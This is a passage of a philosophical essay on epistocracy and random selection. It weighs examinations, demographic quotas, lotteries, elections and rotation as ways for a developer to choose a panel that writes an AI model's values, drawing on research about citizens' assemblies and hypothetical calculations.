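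When everyone has an equal chance of selection, as Benadè and colleagues assume, the epistocrat can balance the traits he can see and lose practically nothing on those he can't. But this result concerns bad luck in the draw, and the religious user suspects that the pool itself leans one way. Any panel of experts breaks the assumption of equal chances, because nine-tenths of the public have no chance of a seat. Gölz writes in *Paper*, his 2019 post on the blog Equality by Lot, that the guarantees no longer hold once people can decline to take part. He adds in the comments that without equal chances, stratification alone won't make a panel representative of arbitrary groups. Ordinary assemblies have the same problem on a smaller scale, since typically only 2 to 5% of the people whom organisers contact are willing to join, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*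 (2020).

Even when everyone has an equal chance of selection, no procedure is best for every hidden group. Benadè and colleagues prove that if one equal-chance method gives a smaller variance than another in some group's representation, it gives a larger variance for some other group. An organiser can therefore do better only by guessing which hidden traits matter and which visible traits correlate with them.

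They tested such bets on the General Social Survey, a large American survey that records people's demographic details and opinions. One of the three authors played the organiser of a fifty-seat panel. He saw the demographic data and five opinions for each of two years, and had to design strata that would also keep the panel representative on five opinions he hadn't seen. His strata beat a simple random draw on every opinion they tested, and in four cases the improvement was worth more than four extra seats. Dividing people only by race and gender did clearly worse. The gains varied a lot by opinion. They were much larger for views on income inequality than for views on park spending, because people who want more money for parks turn up in nearly every demographic group. When the others told him one of the hidden questions for each year and let him adjust his strata, he improved the result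 on one and made it slightly worse on the other.

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, ran a less encouraging test. They took 1,151 people in the United Kingdom who had answered a survey, drew panels of forty from them, and measured how well each panel matched the whole pool on concern about climate change. Their measure of error can be read as the proportion of seats that would have to change hands for a perfect match:

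| How they chose the panel | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Demographic quotas and party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| The same quotas and climate concern itself | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Seven demographic quotas did not reduce the error in climate concern. Adding party brought the error only about 3% below that of a random draw, although party and climate concern are moderately associated in the pool (0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1). Under the formula above, the gain depends on the square of the association, which is about 0.07, so party accounts for only about 7% of the variation in concern. Reducing the variance by 7% reduces the typical error by between 3 and 4%. A quota on a visible trait is of much use only if that trait follows the hidden one very closely.

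The quota on climate concern worked because the researchers could ask people how concerned they were, which nobody can do with a latent trait. If the developer had a question that reliably revealed impatience with religion, it would hardly need to balance the group by gender.

### More traits than seats

The developer might reply that it will balance many traits instead of one. Separate quotas for gender, age and region are usually manageable, but a panel can have the right number of women and of poor people and still have no poor women. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, point out that separate quotas can miss groups such as high-income black women, and that a quota for every combination of traits quickly becomes impossible to satisfy.

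Kalayci and colleagues recorded seven demographic traits with between three and twelve categories each, which gives 38,880 possible combinations for forty seats. A panel of twelve could not include every combination of even four traits with two categories each, because there are sixteen.

Organisers may not need to balance every combination of traits. De Raaij, Procaccia and Psomas (2025) analysed real data in *Does Representation Guarantee Welfare?* and found that balancing every pair of traits looks feasible in practice. This would rule out a panel without any poor women, though not one without any poor, religious women. But the analysis concerns citizens' assemblies, and a developer who can choose only among people who have passed a demanding examination will have fewer candidates for each pair.

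Once the quotas are fixed, it also matters how the panel is chosen from the pool. Many different panels usually meet the same quotas, and some selection algorithms can produce only a tiny fraction of them. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes a method that avoids this and treats people with the same visible traits alike. With this method, the religious user would no longer have reason to suspect that the procedure favours some kind of person within each quota. It would still not address her suspicion about the people who pass the examination.

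### What a balanced panel knows

So far the case for balance has been that it might remove a damaging trait. María Pía Méndez offers another reason for it in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy* (Méndez, 2022), arguing that a mixed group knows things a uniform one doesn't. She accepts the view of most epistocrats that voters generally know what they want but not which policies would bring it about. But she thinks choosing a policy takes two kinds of information. One is about its content, or what the policy consists of, and well-informed people are better at that. The other is about its form, or how to put it into practice in a way that suits the people who will live with it, and that comes largely from experience. An electorate of the well-informed would mostly share one kind of life, so it would lack what she calls experiential information about everyone else's. She names this the Information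 Gap Problem.

Her clearest example is in a later paper, *The Severity of the Information Gap Problem for Epistocracy* (Méndez, 2023). In 2007 a new public transport system called Transantiago replaced the old one in Chile. The planners didn't know enough about which routes mattered most to passengers, and the system had to change once this became obvious. Passengers can know how often their bus should come without having any political knowledge. The panel could make a mistake like the planners'. Its members may know that the model should encourage a seriously ill user to see a doctor, but not know how to say this to someone who is praying to get better.

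Adam Gibbons, a philosopher at Lingnan University, argues in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (Gibbons, 2022) that Méndez exaggerates the problem. Getting a policy to work takes a lot of knowledge of relevant facts, which badly informed citizens lack. Even if the gap is real, it has to be weighed against whatever the better-informed voters add. He also doubts that the chosen group would be as uniform as she assumes. Brennan's proposed examination would cover basic and largely uncontested facts, partly to keep it fair, so many people could pass it. Nobody has established how far their preferences differ from everyone else's. Some versions of epistocracy would hardly have the problem. Under Mill's extra votes, for example, politicians would still need the support of less educated voters.

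Méndez replies that every form of epistocracy reduces the weight of the less informed, since that is its purpose, and that for most people a vote is the only binding way to make their preferences known. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Gibbons's point about weighing losses against benefits. Neither estimates how large the loss is.

Her example also shows that people can supply information without holding power. The Chilean planners could have asked passengers about their routes, and she recommends a better flow of information between citizens and experts. The developer could ask devout users how they would like the model to speak to them, without giving any of them a seat on the panel. But a panel that found religious people tiresome might not listen carefully to the answers, and a member who had lived a religious life could tell the others when they had misunderstood.

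Quotas are more dependable at supplying missing experience than at preventing bias. A woman who grew up poor and later passed the examination may have picked up all the attitudes of the others who passed, but she still knows what it is like to be poor. That knowledge can go out of date, and she can't speak for everyone who grew up poor.

Méndez appeals to the idea that people in a particular social position can have better access to certain truths. Estlund would still object to using this idea to argue for giving some groups extra power. He considers a similar argument, that rural voters have a valuable perspective city people lack, and replies that being rural might also go with limitations that cancel the benefit, such as being bound by tradition or irrationally fond of open spaces. Similarly, he answers the claim that victims of injustice understand justice best by saying that whatever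 gave them the insight may also have damaged them. The doubter can therefore raise the demographic objection against the people a quota brings in as easily as against those it keeps out. A quota that only restores a group to its share of the population is less vulnerable to this than one that gives it more, because the developer doesn't have to claim that the group is wiser than others.

### Members as tokens of their groups

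Quotas also raise a moral question, separate from how well the panel judges. Supporters of replacing elections with lotteries reassure the many citizens without power that someone demographically like them will have it. Brennan and the philosopher Christopher Freiman object to such proposals, arguing that there is something morally problematic about treating individual citizens as tokens of their groups, even if demographic facts predict very well how people vote.

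The argument applies most directly to a developer who tells the religious user that she has nothing to complain about because there are two religious people on the panel. She didn't choose them, and they may disagree with her about most things. It applies less well to a developer who uses quotas only to make a shared mistake less likely, much as a polling company balances its sample by age, and who doesn't claim that any member represents anyone. Even then, some panel members will know they were chosen partly because of their sex or religion, and the qualified people who lost out will know it too.

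Kalayci and colleagues asked members of the public which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Political party and views on climate change generally mattered more to them than gender, ethnicity or education did. One respondent cared only about sharing a representative's views, and complained, "You end up stereotyping to try and get that result, which is grim." Another didn't think that ethnicity, gender or disability should matter to who represents her personally, but still wanted the assembly to include people from those groups. This distinction is sensible, and the argument from tokens applies only to personal representation. When the researchers asked which other attributes would help, the most common suggestions were qualities like listening and openness, which censuses don't record.

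Quotas might also change how panel members behave. A reader of Gölz's post worried that stratifying by certain traits implies that those traits naturally cause differences of opinion, and so hardens divisions that a panel ought to overcome. Gölz agreed that members might come to see their stratum as a constituency and defend its interests instead of keeping an open mind. He suggested drawing several people from each stratum, so that members can see how much people in the same stratum disagree. A panel of twelve could do that for men and women, but not for every combination of gender, class and religion.

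## Choosing by lottery

The developer could also choose members by lottery. If it draws twelve names at random from everyone who passed the examination, it can't favour its friends or pick people for their opinions. But 60% of those who passed are impatient with religion, so on average 60% of the panel will be too, and a member's chance of picking the better rule stays at 0.52. The lottery therefore doesn't address the religious user's worry that the pool is biased.

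The result changes if the developer draws twelve names from the whole public and then teaches all twelve what the examination covers. One person in five has the trait, as in the town, and training adds its 0.10 to everybody's chance:

| | Share with the trait | Average chance of picking the better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the qualified pool | 60% | 0.52 |
| The public as it is | 20% | 0.55 |
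| Drawn from the public, then trained | 20% | 0.64 |

In Ingham and Wiens's diagram, choosing people by lottery and then training them removes the arrow from background to competence, because the draw now determines who becomes competent. Medical researchers do the same when they toss a coin to decide which patients get a drug. In a statin trial run this way, the patients who get the drug start at no higher risk than those who don't, so any later difference between the groups must come from the drug or from luck.

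A random draw from the public also gives every trait, on average, the same share it has in the public, including traits that someone raising Estlund's objection suspects without proof. Quotas within the qualified pool can't do that.

### López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery

The political scientist Claudio López-Guerra proposed choosing voters by lottery in 2011. He sets out the scheme again, and answers its critics, in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*. Before each election, a random draw would take the vote away from everyone except a small sample of citizens. He calls this the exclusionary sortition (sortition means choosing by lot), because it only excludes people. The remaining citizens, or "pre-voters", would go through what he calls a competence-building process before voting, for example by meeting in groups like juries to study the candidates. Everyone would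 go back into the draw for the next election.

Before the training, the pre-voters are a representative sample of the electorate, so if they voted then, the result would be the same as under universal suffrage. Any difference in the result must come from the training. López-Guerra leaves nearly everything else open, including the size of the sample, whether pre-voters are paid, whether they may refuse, and who decides what they need to learn. He asks readers to imagine the most appealing version, since people who disagreed with one detail might otherwise reject the whole idea.

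Ingham and Wiens think some versions of this scheme escape their objection if three assumptions hold. The sample must be large enough, because a small one can differ from the public by chance. Everyone drawn must take part, or the pre-voters will again share whatever made them willing. And the training must, on average, raise a person's chance of voting correctly. The typical pre-voter will then do better than the typical voter under universal suffrage.

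The assumption about training is easier to satisfy than it looks, because it concerns the average across members, and the four-fifths without the trait can offset poor results among the rest. If training did nothing for people with the trait, the lottery would still average 0.62. If it gave them more sophisticated reasons for their impatience and so lowered their chance from 0.30 to 0.20, the average would be 0.60, still well above the public's 0.55.

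### Brennan's test after the training

Brennan cites the lottery as a form of epistocracy to which the demographic objection doesn't apply. But his 2018 article requires pre-voters to pass the competence-building exercises as well as take part in them, a condition that Ingham and Wiens can't find in López-Guerra. This brings selection back at the last stage. People from some professions or classes may find the test easier even after identical training, and may share the prejudices of those backgrounds. Partisans may try harder because they want the public recognition. The organisers may let their own opinions into the briefing materials and the questions, which would make people who already agree with them more likely to pass.

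Suppose the developer trains the whole town of 1,000 and then tests everyone. If 90% of the people with the trait pass and only 20% of the others do, 180 of the 200 people with the trait get through, along with 160 of the other 800. People with the trait then make up 53% of the 340 who pass, and the average chance of picking the better rule among those who pass is 0.541, slightly worse than the untrained public's. The ratio between these pass rates is smaller than on the original examination, which 30% of the townspeople with the trait passed and only 5% of the others.

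A gentler test does less damage:

| Pass rate with the trait | Pass rate without it | Share with the trait among those who pass | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 0.640 |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 0.618 |
| 90% | 40% | 36% | 0.592 |
| 90% | 20% | 53% | 0.541 |

The group does worse than the public only if people with the trait are more than four times as likely to pass as people without it. But in every row below the top one, the group does worse than it would with no test.

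The table is unfair to Brennan in assuming that training helps everybody equally, which would make a test pointless. He wants a test because he expects many people to learn nothing from the training. Suppose instead that training helps only those who pass, with the same pass rates of 90% and 20%. Without a test, the whole group would average 0.574, because most members gained nothing. Those who pass would still average 0.541, so the test still lowers the average. If 34% of people had still passed, but the trait had not affected who passed, the test would have raised the average from 0.574 to 0.64. Whether to have a test therefore depends on what else the people who pass have in common, which is what the doubter asked about the original examination.

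Brennan may not need the condition. In his 2020 post on 200 Proof Liberals, he describes the lottery again and says only that voters must undergo the exercises and that the government pays them to do so. He also ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give to advantaged voters, and puts the lottery second, ahead of universal suffrage, because advantaged people turn out in greater numbers at ordinary elections. That comparison is reasonable if nearly everyone drawn takes part. If most people refuse, the lottery may have a worse turnout problem than the elections it replaces.

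### Who accepts an invitation

Refusing to take part has the same effect on the panel as failing a test. If 9% of the people with the trait accept the developer's invitation and 2% of the others do, 3.4% of the public accept. Then 53% of the volunteers have the trait, the same share as among the people who passed the test.

An overall rate that low is normal for citizens' assemblies. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto 2025) reports a median of 4% across the 343 cases in an OECD database that gave a rate, with nine in ten below 11%. These figures are rough, because about half the cases in the database give no rate and organisers count in different ways. For example, the organisers of the United Kingdom's 2017 assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to join the pool, so they could have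 reported either 55% or 23%.

Low acceptance is a problem because people don't refuse at random. In one of the few studies of those who refuse, the political scientist Vincent Jacquet found that some were busy or preferred to concentrate on their private lives, while others disliked public meetings, felt politically incompetent, or thought the assembly would make no difference. Kübler and Rochat review the evidence in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* and report that educated and politically active people are usually over-represented, even after organisers have tried to correct this. Lisbon's citizens' assembly didn't use stratified selection, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that its members more often had white-collar jobs and more schooling, as elected officials do. In *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, Ballangé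 (2025) studied the European Union's citizens' panels of 2021 and 2022 and argues that differences in education, gender and social background often grow when such bodies work across regions or countries.

Quotas can correct for differences in schooling and jobs, but two experiments in Austria found differences that quotas miss. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) studied nine one-day assemblies on how to handle future crises, to which the national statistics office had invited 14,999 people. The researchers measured locus of control, which is how far people believe that what happens to them depends on their own actions rather than on luck or other people. Those who attended averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.50 for a survey sample of the Austrian public. The difference is more than half a standard deviation, which is large for a personality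 measure.

This difference might matter to the religious user. Someone who thinks people make their own luck may have little patience with a user who leaves her illness in God's hands. Nobody has tested this connection, so it is a guess, but it gives her a more specific reason for suspicion than the possibility that volunteers are unusual.

The other experiment concerned the Good Council for Redistribution, which the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up in 2024 to decide what to do with €25 million of her money. Fifty residents met over six weekends to discuss the distribution of wealth. The organisers invited 10,000 people at random and used an algorithm to match the council to the population. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, compared the members with volunteers who weren't chosen and with a separate sample of the public. The demographic match was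 good, but the people willing to serve were more politically engaged than the public and more in favour of redistribution. The subject had attracted people who already had views on it, and an examination in the ethics of AI might do the same.

Some members also drop out after accepting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) gives dropout rates for 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, and the groups with substantially higher rates tend to be financially and socially marginalised. Long training would probably make this worse, so a developer that trains its members thoroughly may end up with a less representative panel than one that trains them for a weekend.

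Ingham and Wiens recognize that participation is a problem, but think it reasonable to expect everyone to take part if the government makes it compulsory or pays enough. Pay alone may not be enough. The Good Council paid its members and provided childcare and interpreters, and its volunteers still leaned one way, although higher pay might have attracted others. The wording of the invitation can help a little. In the experiment by Bechtold and colleagues, more people accepted when the letter stressed the value of hearing different views than when it asked for ideas and solutions, as the usual letter does. The new letter also brought in people whose locus of control was about 0.13 lower, but most of the gap of 0.45 remained.

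Making service compulsory would work better, although even American juries, which are compulsory, tend to be whiter, older and better educated than the public, according to research that Spada and Peixoto cite. A government can fine people who don't turn up, but a company that wants twelve members of the public to write its model's values has to rely on those who agree.

The damage depends on how strongly the trait affects the decision to accept. In the experiment by Bechtold and colleagues, people with a secondary school leaving certificate had about 2.4 times the odds of accepting. If impatience with religion had an effect of that size, about 38% of volunteers would have the trait, and the volunteers would average 0.59 after training. The lottery would lose more than half its advantage over the public but would still do better. It would lose the whole advantage only if people with the trait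 were four times as likely to serve. That could happen if they were also 1.7 times as likely to stay to the end, or if the trait went with a strong interest in the subject. So self-selection weakens the lottery considerably, but the evidence from assemblies doesn't show that it is usually strong enough to cancel the benefit of training.

### How far a small panel can stray

Even with full participation, a single draw can produce an unrepresentative panel by chance. The standard error measures how much the trait's share on a panel typically differs from its share in the group. For a group share *p* and a panel of *k* members, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). If 20% of the group has the trait, the standard error is about 11.5 percentage points for a panel of twelve and 4 points for a panel of a hundred. A panel of twelve would have between two and three members with the trait on average, but could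 easily have one or four.

This matters less than one might expect, because a trained panel averages less than the public only if more than half its members, at least seven of the twelve, have the trait. That happens in about 0.4% of draws from the public but about 67% of draws from the qualified pool. A larger panel reduces the risk of an unlucky draw but doesn't correct for a biased pool. In a town large enough to supply a panel of a hundred from a pool with the same 60% share, people with the trait would be a majority in about 97% of draws.

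A panel of twelve is still very small for other purposes. A religious minority that makes up 5% of the public would have no member on 54% of panels of twelve, and on fewer than 1% of panels of a hundred. The model might then treat its members badly because nobody on the panel knew anything about their lives. Spada and Peixoto point out that the typical assembly of forty is too small to reveal much about a divided public. If 60% of citizens favour a policy, the share on such a panel can easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who first proposed assemblies of this sort, wanted about a thousand members.

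Many guides for organisers recommend that an assembly adopt only proposals that about 80% of its members support. Defenders argue that if 80% agree, a sampling error of nearly 30 points would still leave a majority of the public on the same side. On a panel of twelve, the threshold would be ten votes. It would stop a bare majority with a shared bias from imposing its view, but seven impatient members could also block a rule that the other five wanted. Somebody would also have to decide what the model does when the panel can't agree, and that person would not have been chosen by lottery.

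A larger panel also doesn't remove the chance that comes from discussion, where a persuasive speaker or an early misunderstanding can lead two identical groups to different conclusions. Spada and Peixoto conclude that organisers would have to run several assemblies side by side and combine the results, which they say nobody has yet done with a large representative sample. They think this is practical when each group ranks the same list of options. It is much harder when the groups write their own, as a panel drafting a model's values would.

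### Whether ordinary members can learn enough

The figure of 0.64 is based on the assumption that training helps people drawn at random as much as it helps those who chose to study. Brennan doubts this. He doesn't believe that a couple of days of deliberation can teach voters what they need to know, since most undergraduates still don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester.

López-Guerra replies that Brennan asks voters to learn the wrong thing. They need to know which policy is likely to work better, but not why, or how economists found out. He calls the opposite view the expertise fallacy. A parent can decide competently about a child's brain surgery by consulting several neurologists, without becoming one. Similarly, the organisers could require candidates to make specific proposals, have fifty randomly chosen economics professors score them, and give the scores to the pre-voters.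 He also argues that competence has a threshold. An MIT mathematician is no better at adding single digits than anyone else with basic training, and López-Guerra thinks choosing between a few candidates is fairly undemanding too. He accepts that quite a few pre-voters would probably not take in what they were taught, but sees no evidence that this would make the electorate as a whole choose worse.

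This is a good reply where experts can say which option works better. It is weaker for much of what the panel decides, such as how to talk to a woman who is praying to recover, because no specialist can rank the options and the members have to judge for themselves.

In *Sortition and cognitive ability* (2026), Brian Kogelmann worries that replacing elected legislators with citizens chosen by lot would make government worse, because ordinary citizens have lower cognitive ability than the people they would replace. Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher who defends such proposals, reports that people usually raise this worry only delicately, in conversation after a talk. Kogelmann thinks some versions of it are implausibly strong but a qualified version is right. He thinks this version should affect how we judge lotteries but doesn't rule them out.

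He makes the comparison with elected officials, but the same doubt applies to people who have passed a hard examination. López-Guerra avoids it by assuming that anyone of ordinary intelligence could acquire the knowledge needed to pass a voting test. If that is false, a lottery has a drawback that its defenders tend to leave out. People who pass the examination tend to be more able as well as more impatient with religion, and ability improves judgement. Drawing from the public instead loses the helpful traits of the qualified pool along with the damaging ones.

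If training adds only 0.05 for people drawn at random, the lottery's average falls from 0.64 to 0.59. The qualified pool, at 0.52, would catch up if its members' greater ability added another 0.07 beyond their training. This is not an absurd amount, and someone who believes it can reasonably prefer the examined panel. If the lottery's members learned nothing, they would still average 0.54, and the pool would need only 0.02. So an epistocrat who thinks the examination picks out talent has a better reply to the religious user than one who thinks it only measures what people have studied. But he needs evidence that this talent helps with the kind of question she cares about, and a talent for examinations may not.

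### Who chooses the trainers

Ilya Somin, a law professor who has criticised the lottery, argues that whoever designs the course of deliberations would have "enormous opportunity and incentive to skew it". López-Guerra concedes the danger and says that universal suffrage may be the safer choice in countries where good design can't contain it. But he says a competency test is just as easy to manipulate, since somebody has to write the questions. The comparison seems fair, but it defends the lottery only against other epistocrats. It gives citizens who want to keep universal suffrage no reason to abandon it.

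In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg thinks the danger of elite influence depends on the job. Most proposals ask randomly chosen citizens to make laws, and he argues that such open-ended work gives elites room to steer them, so he would rather have the citizens oversee officials. Writing a model's values is also very open-ended. The panel's members would depend on the developer's staff to explain what the model can do, which rules are feasible to train and what went wrong last time, and the staff may well have preferences about the outcome.

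The trainers may also cause the trait. Ingham and Wiens mostly discuss attributes that people have before they become competent. Drawing names at random deals with those, but not with attitudes that people pick up in the course. If the teachers find religious users tiresome, some members may come to feel the same without noticing. If training added 0.10 to everyone's chance but passed the impatience to more than three in eight of the members who arrived without it, more than half the panel would have it, and the panel would still be worse than the public. The training would then not help on average, and the scheme would fail one of the conditions for escaping the objection.

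The Good Council offers some evidence about the effects of teaching. Its members heard from scholars, campaigning organisations and practitioners, and Disslbacher and colleagues isolated the effect of taking part by comparing members with volunteers whom the algorithm had not selected. Members learned a good deal about how wealth is distributed. Their general support for redistribution didn't rise on average, which suggests that the speakers didn't simply convert them, though most supported it already. They did converge on particular tax proposals, including an allowance of €1 million. The experiment doesn't show whether they converged because the evidence supported those proposals or because they had all listened to the same people.

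The specialists are also open to the demographic objection. The fifty economists in López-Guerra's scheme are drawn at random from a qualified pool, and a doubter can suspect economists of sharing a damaging trait as easily as she can suspect Mill's graduates. Her suspicion carries less weight if the economists answer only narrow questions, such as whether a tax cut will raise growth, for the same reason that we can leave bridge design to engineers. It carries more weight if they also choose which questions the members hear about.

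A developer could reduce these risks by training separate panels under teachers who disagree, or by letting religious organisations write part of the course. If panels with different teachers reached the same rule, no single teacher's bias would explain it. This would cost more, and the developer would still decide which organisations to ask.

### Whether a trained lottery is still an epistocracy

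Ingham and Wiens remark that people might not call López-Guerra's scheme an epistocracy, since many who describe themselves as democrats now defend government by lot. Brennan does count it as one. Its voters know more than nonvoters and have power that others lack, so it fits the broad definition. But they know more because they were picked in a draw that could have picked anybody, so they weren't given power for knowing more.

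Under a lottery, who should rule no longer depends on whether a few people know better than the rest. An epistocrat who cares only about good decisions loses nothing by giving up the claim that some people are wiser, and he has an answer to the doubter that the defender of an examination lacks. Mill would object, because he wanted a country's institutions to show that some opinions are worth more than others.

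Estlund could still ask what entitles the people drawn to decide for everyone else. He treats equal voting as the default, so an equal chance of a vote needs its own justification. López-Guerra thinks the lottery respects equality because nobody has a stronger claim to power than anyone else before the draw. He compares it to a society that picks people at random to live as billionaires for a day. They would hardly come to look down on others, since they return to ordinary life the next morning. He admits that voters differ from these billionaires because their choices last, but points out that anyone not drawn this time could be drawn next time.

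The religious user is in a weaker position than that citizen. If the developer appoints only one panel, she may never get a chance to write the model's values. If most of those invited agreed to serve, she can no longer object that the panel comes from people likely to be impatient with her, but she can object that the developer chose who taught the panel's members rather than leaving that choice to a lottery.

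## Electing experts and rotating them

A religious user who thinks the panel judges badly has no way to remove it, whereas citizens can at least vote their legislators out. Rotation also limits how long anyone keeps power, because every member leaves after a fixed term.

Estlund objects to power that people hold because they are supposedly wiser, and a legislator can say that she holds hers because she won an election. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* he is "not sure" he would want to reject two departures from equal voting. One is the greater power of elected legislators, appointed officials and judges. The other is the extra weight that electoral districts give some voters, such as the Rhode Islander whose vote counts for more than a New Yorker's in choosing Congress and the president.

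### What office does to a person

Landa and Pevnick argue in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that a well-designed representative government is itself an epistocracy and escapes the demographic objection. Their "treatment model" describes how holding office affects a person, whoever she is. An ordinary voter has little reason to study policy, because one vote among millions almost never changes the result. A legislator has more reason to study it, because her vote is much more likely to be decisive. She also wants to keep her job, so she has a reason to consider how her decisions will affect the people who can vote her out.

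The model needs both effects. If an official's vote matters but nobody can remove her, she may use it to help herself or her friends, and Landa and Pevnick expect this to be worse than having neither effect. Accountability also works badly when power is spread among thousands of people, because policies succeed or fail through many people's choices and a good deal of luck, and voters can't sensibly reward or punish any one person for the result.

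Voters need to know much less than officials. They can see that the economy is doing badly without knowing how to fix it. They may not even have to pay close attention, because an official who knows the press could easily expose her has a reason to behave well even when nobody is looking.

Under this model, holding office would make any reasonably able person more competent, even if all citizens were equally competent beforehand. Voters don't have to pick out a specially qualified group, so someone raising the demographic objection has no such group to suspect.

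In practice, though, elections do select people, so Ingham and Wiens say their argument works provided that the people elected are "at baseline" at least as likely as ordinary citizens to support good policies. They compare it to a health study. If researchers recruit people who are at least as healthy as average and pay them to do something that improves health, the recruits will end up healthier than average, but the researchers couldn't count on that if the recruits were sicker to begin with.

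Suppose the incentives of office add 0.10 to anyone's chance of picking the better rule, as the examination did, and ignore any earlier training. If 20% of the people elected are impatient with religion, as in the public, their average chance starts at 0.54 and rises to 0.64. If 60% are, it starts at 0.42 and rises to 0.52, which is below the untrained public's average of 0.54. Those elected match the untrained public when about 53% of them are impatient with religion. So people who start out worse than the public can still end up better, but only if the starting gap is less than 0.10, and a defender of elections would have to show that it is.

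### Who wins elections

Real elections probably don't meet the condition. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, acknowledge that elections don't produce a cross-section of the public. A candidate has to stand out through fame, family, wealth or past success, and that takes time and money. They cite figures showing that nearly half the members of the United States Congress were worth more than a million dollars, over 80% were men and more than half were lawyers or bankers. In their paper on epistocracy they add that elections in large countries may favour people who are unusually ambitious, arrogant and shameless.

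None of this proves that legislators start out as worse judges of policy, and some may start out better. But ambition drives people to run for office much as it drives them to study for an exam, so the doubter can suspect candidates for the same reasons she suspects graduates. The incentives of office don't answer her objection, because they improve the people who hold it without changing who those people are.

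### Voting out a trait that nobody has named

Landa and Pevnick's second model concerns whom the voters choose. If some bias makes officials produce worse results, voters who see the results should replace those officials, and keep doing so until the bad results stop. Some elections will make things worse, but they claim that these mistakes will tend to be rarer and smaller than the improvements.

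Elections have an advantage over quotas, which can only balance traits that somebody has thought of and can measure. Voters who judge by results don't need to know what is wrong with an official, so in principle they can remove people with latent or even conjectural traits.

The effect can be large. Suppose voters elect the panel from the qualified pool, where 60% have the trait. At the end of each term, they can see whether eleven of the panel's decisions turned out well. They re-elect every member who was right on at least six and replace the rest from the same pool. A member without the trait is right 70% of the time and has a 92% chance of keeping her seat, while a member with it is right 40% of the time and has a 25% chance. The share of the panel with the trait falls to 44% after one election and 33% after two, and settles at about 13%, lower than the trait's share in the public.

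That result assumes that voters can see which decisions were right and who made them. Landa and Pevnick accept that people may keep disagreeing about what counts as bias and that a majority may ignore an official's bias against a minority. They reply that direct democracy is no better, since the same majority could vote for the biased policy itself. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help the religious user. If the panel's mistakes mostly hurt devout users and other voters didn't notice, members with the trait would be re-elected as often as the rest, and the share would stay at 60%. Each voter also has only one vote to judge a member's whole record, so a member who handles most questions well can keep her seat despite treating devout users badly.

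Landa and Pevnick (2022), in *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy*, argue that we can prefer one method to another without agreeing on the right answers in advance. To forecast an election, for example, we would trust a prediction market over an astrologer, because the market rewards people for revealing what they know. But we can eventually check a forecast against the result, and everyone can see a recession, whereas no event will settle how a model should have answered a woman who was praying to recover.

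Voters also need candidates who differ. If everyone who can stand for the panel has the trait, replacing one member with another achieves nothing.

Landa and Pevnick call their models aspirational and don't claim that existing legislatures work this well. They say that many real democracies have failed to adopt the institutions that would make the models true. Critics therefore can't refute the models by pointing to bad politicians, but Landa and Pevnick also have no working example to support them.

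The model explains why Landa and Pevnick oppose term limits, which people often support as a cure for bias. If voters must replace good officials as well as bad ones, they lose much of what they have learned. The same invented election gives very different results depending on how often a member may be re-elected:

| Re-election | Long-run share with the trait | Average chance of picking the better rule |
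|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 0.52 |
| Once | 49% | 0.55 |
| Without limit | 13% | 0.66 |

If members can be re-elected once, the panel only matches the public in how common the trait is. If they always leave after one term, the elections can't make the trait less common on the panel.

### What rotation averages out

Rotation is the rule in the top row of that table, in which everybody leaves after one term. Suppose the developer replaces the whole panel every year by lottery. Ten successive panels contain 120 people, so the standard error of their combined share is much smaller than the 11.5 points for a single panel drawn from the public:

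| Ten panels of twelve, drawn from | Expected share with the trait | Standard error | Average chance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 20% | 3.7 points | 0.64 |
| The qualified pool | 60% | 4.5 points | 0.52 |

After a hundred panels, the standard errors would be only 1.2 and 1.4 points. Rotation averages out the chance error in any single draw, but it can't remove the examination's bias, because every panel's members have passed the same examination.

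Averaging over successive panels does help small groups. Over ten panels drawn from the public, a religious minority that is 5% of the population would have six members in total on average, with about a 0.2% chance of having none. Most panels would still have nobody from the minority, but a later panel could correct an earlier one's mistakes. But in a series drawn from the pool, about two panels in three would have a majority with the trait, so a panel that corrected a mistake would often be replaced by one that repeated it.

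### The citizens' council of East Belgium

The German-speaking region of East Belgium has a permanent citizens' council whose members rotate. The regional parliament voted to create it in February 2019, according to Chwalisz's *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (2019). Its 24 members serve for eighteen months, and eight leave every six months. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), the council chooses subjects for temporary citizens' panels, which make recommendations to parliament. Parliament must debate these twice within a year but doesn't have to follow them. This is close to the role Landa and Pevnick would give randomly chosen citizens, which is to inform elected officials without deciding for them.

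Residents over sixteen who hold no public office can be drawn for a panel, and they are free to refuse. Council members are drawn by lot from people who have already served on a panel, so that they have some experience of the process. Each step filters the candidates. If people with some trait were 2.4 times as likely as others to accept a place on a panel, and 2.4 times as likely again to go on to the council, a trait that 20% of the public had would reach about 38% on the panels and 59% on the council. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that two moderate filters in a row could skew the membership as much as the developer's examination, and that replacing eight members every six months would not correct it.

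### Permanent subjection to others

In a passage of *Democratic Authority* that Landa and Pevnick quote, Estlund complains that unequal voting leaves some citizens "formally and permanently subjected" to others. Rotation changes that relationship, because nobody is ruled permanently by the same individuals.

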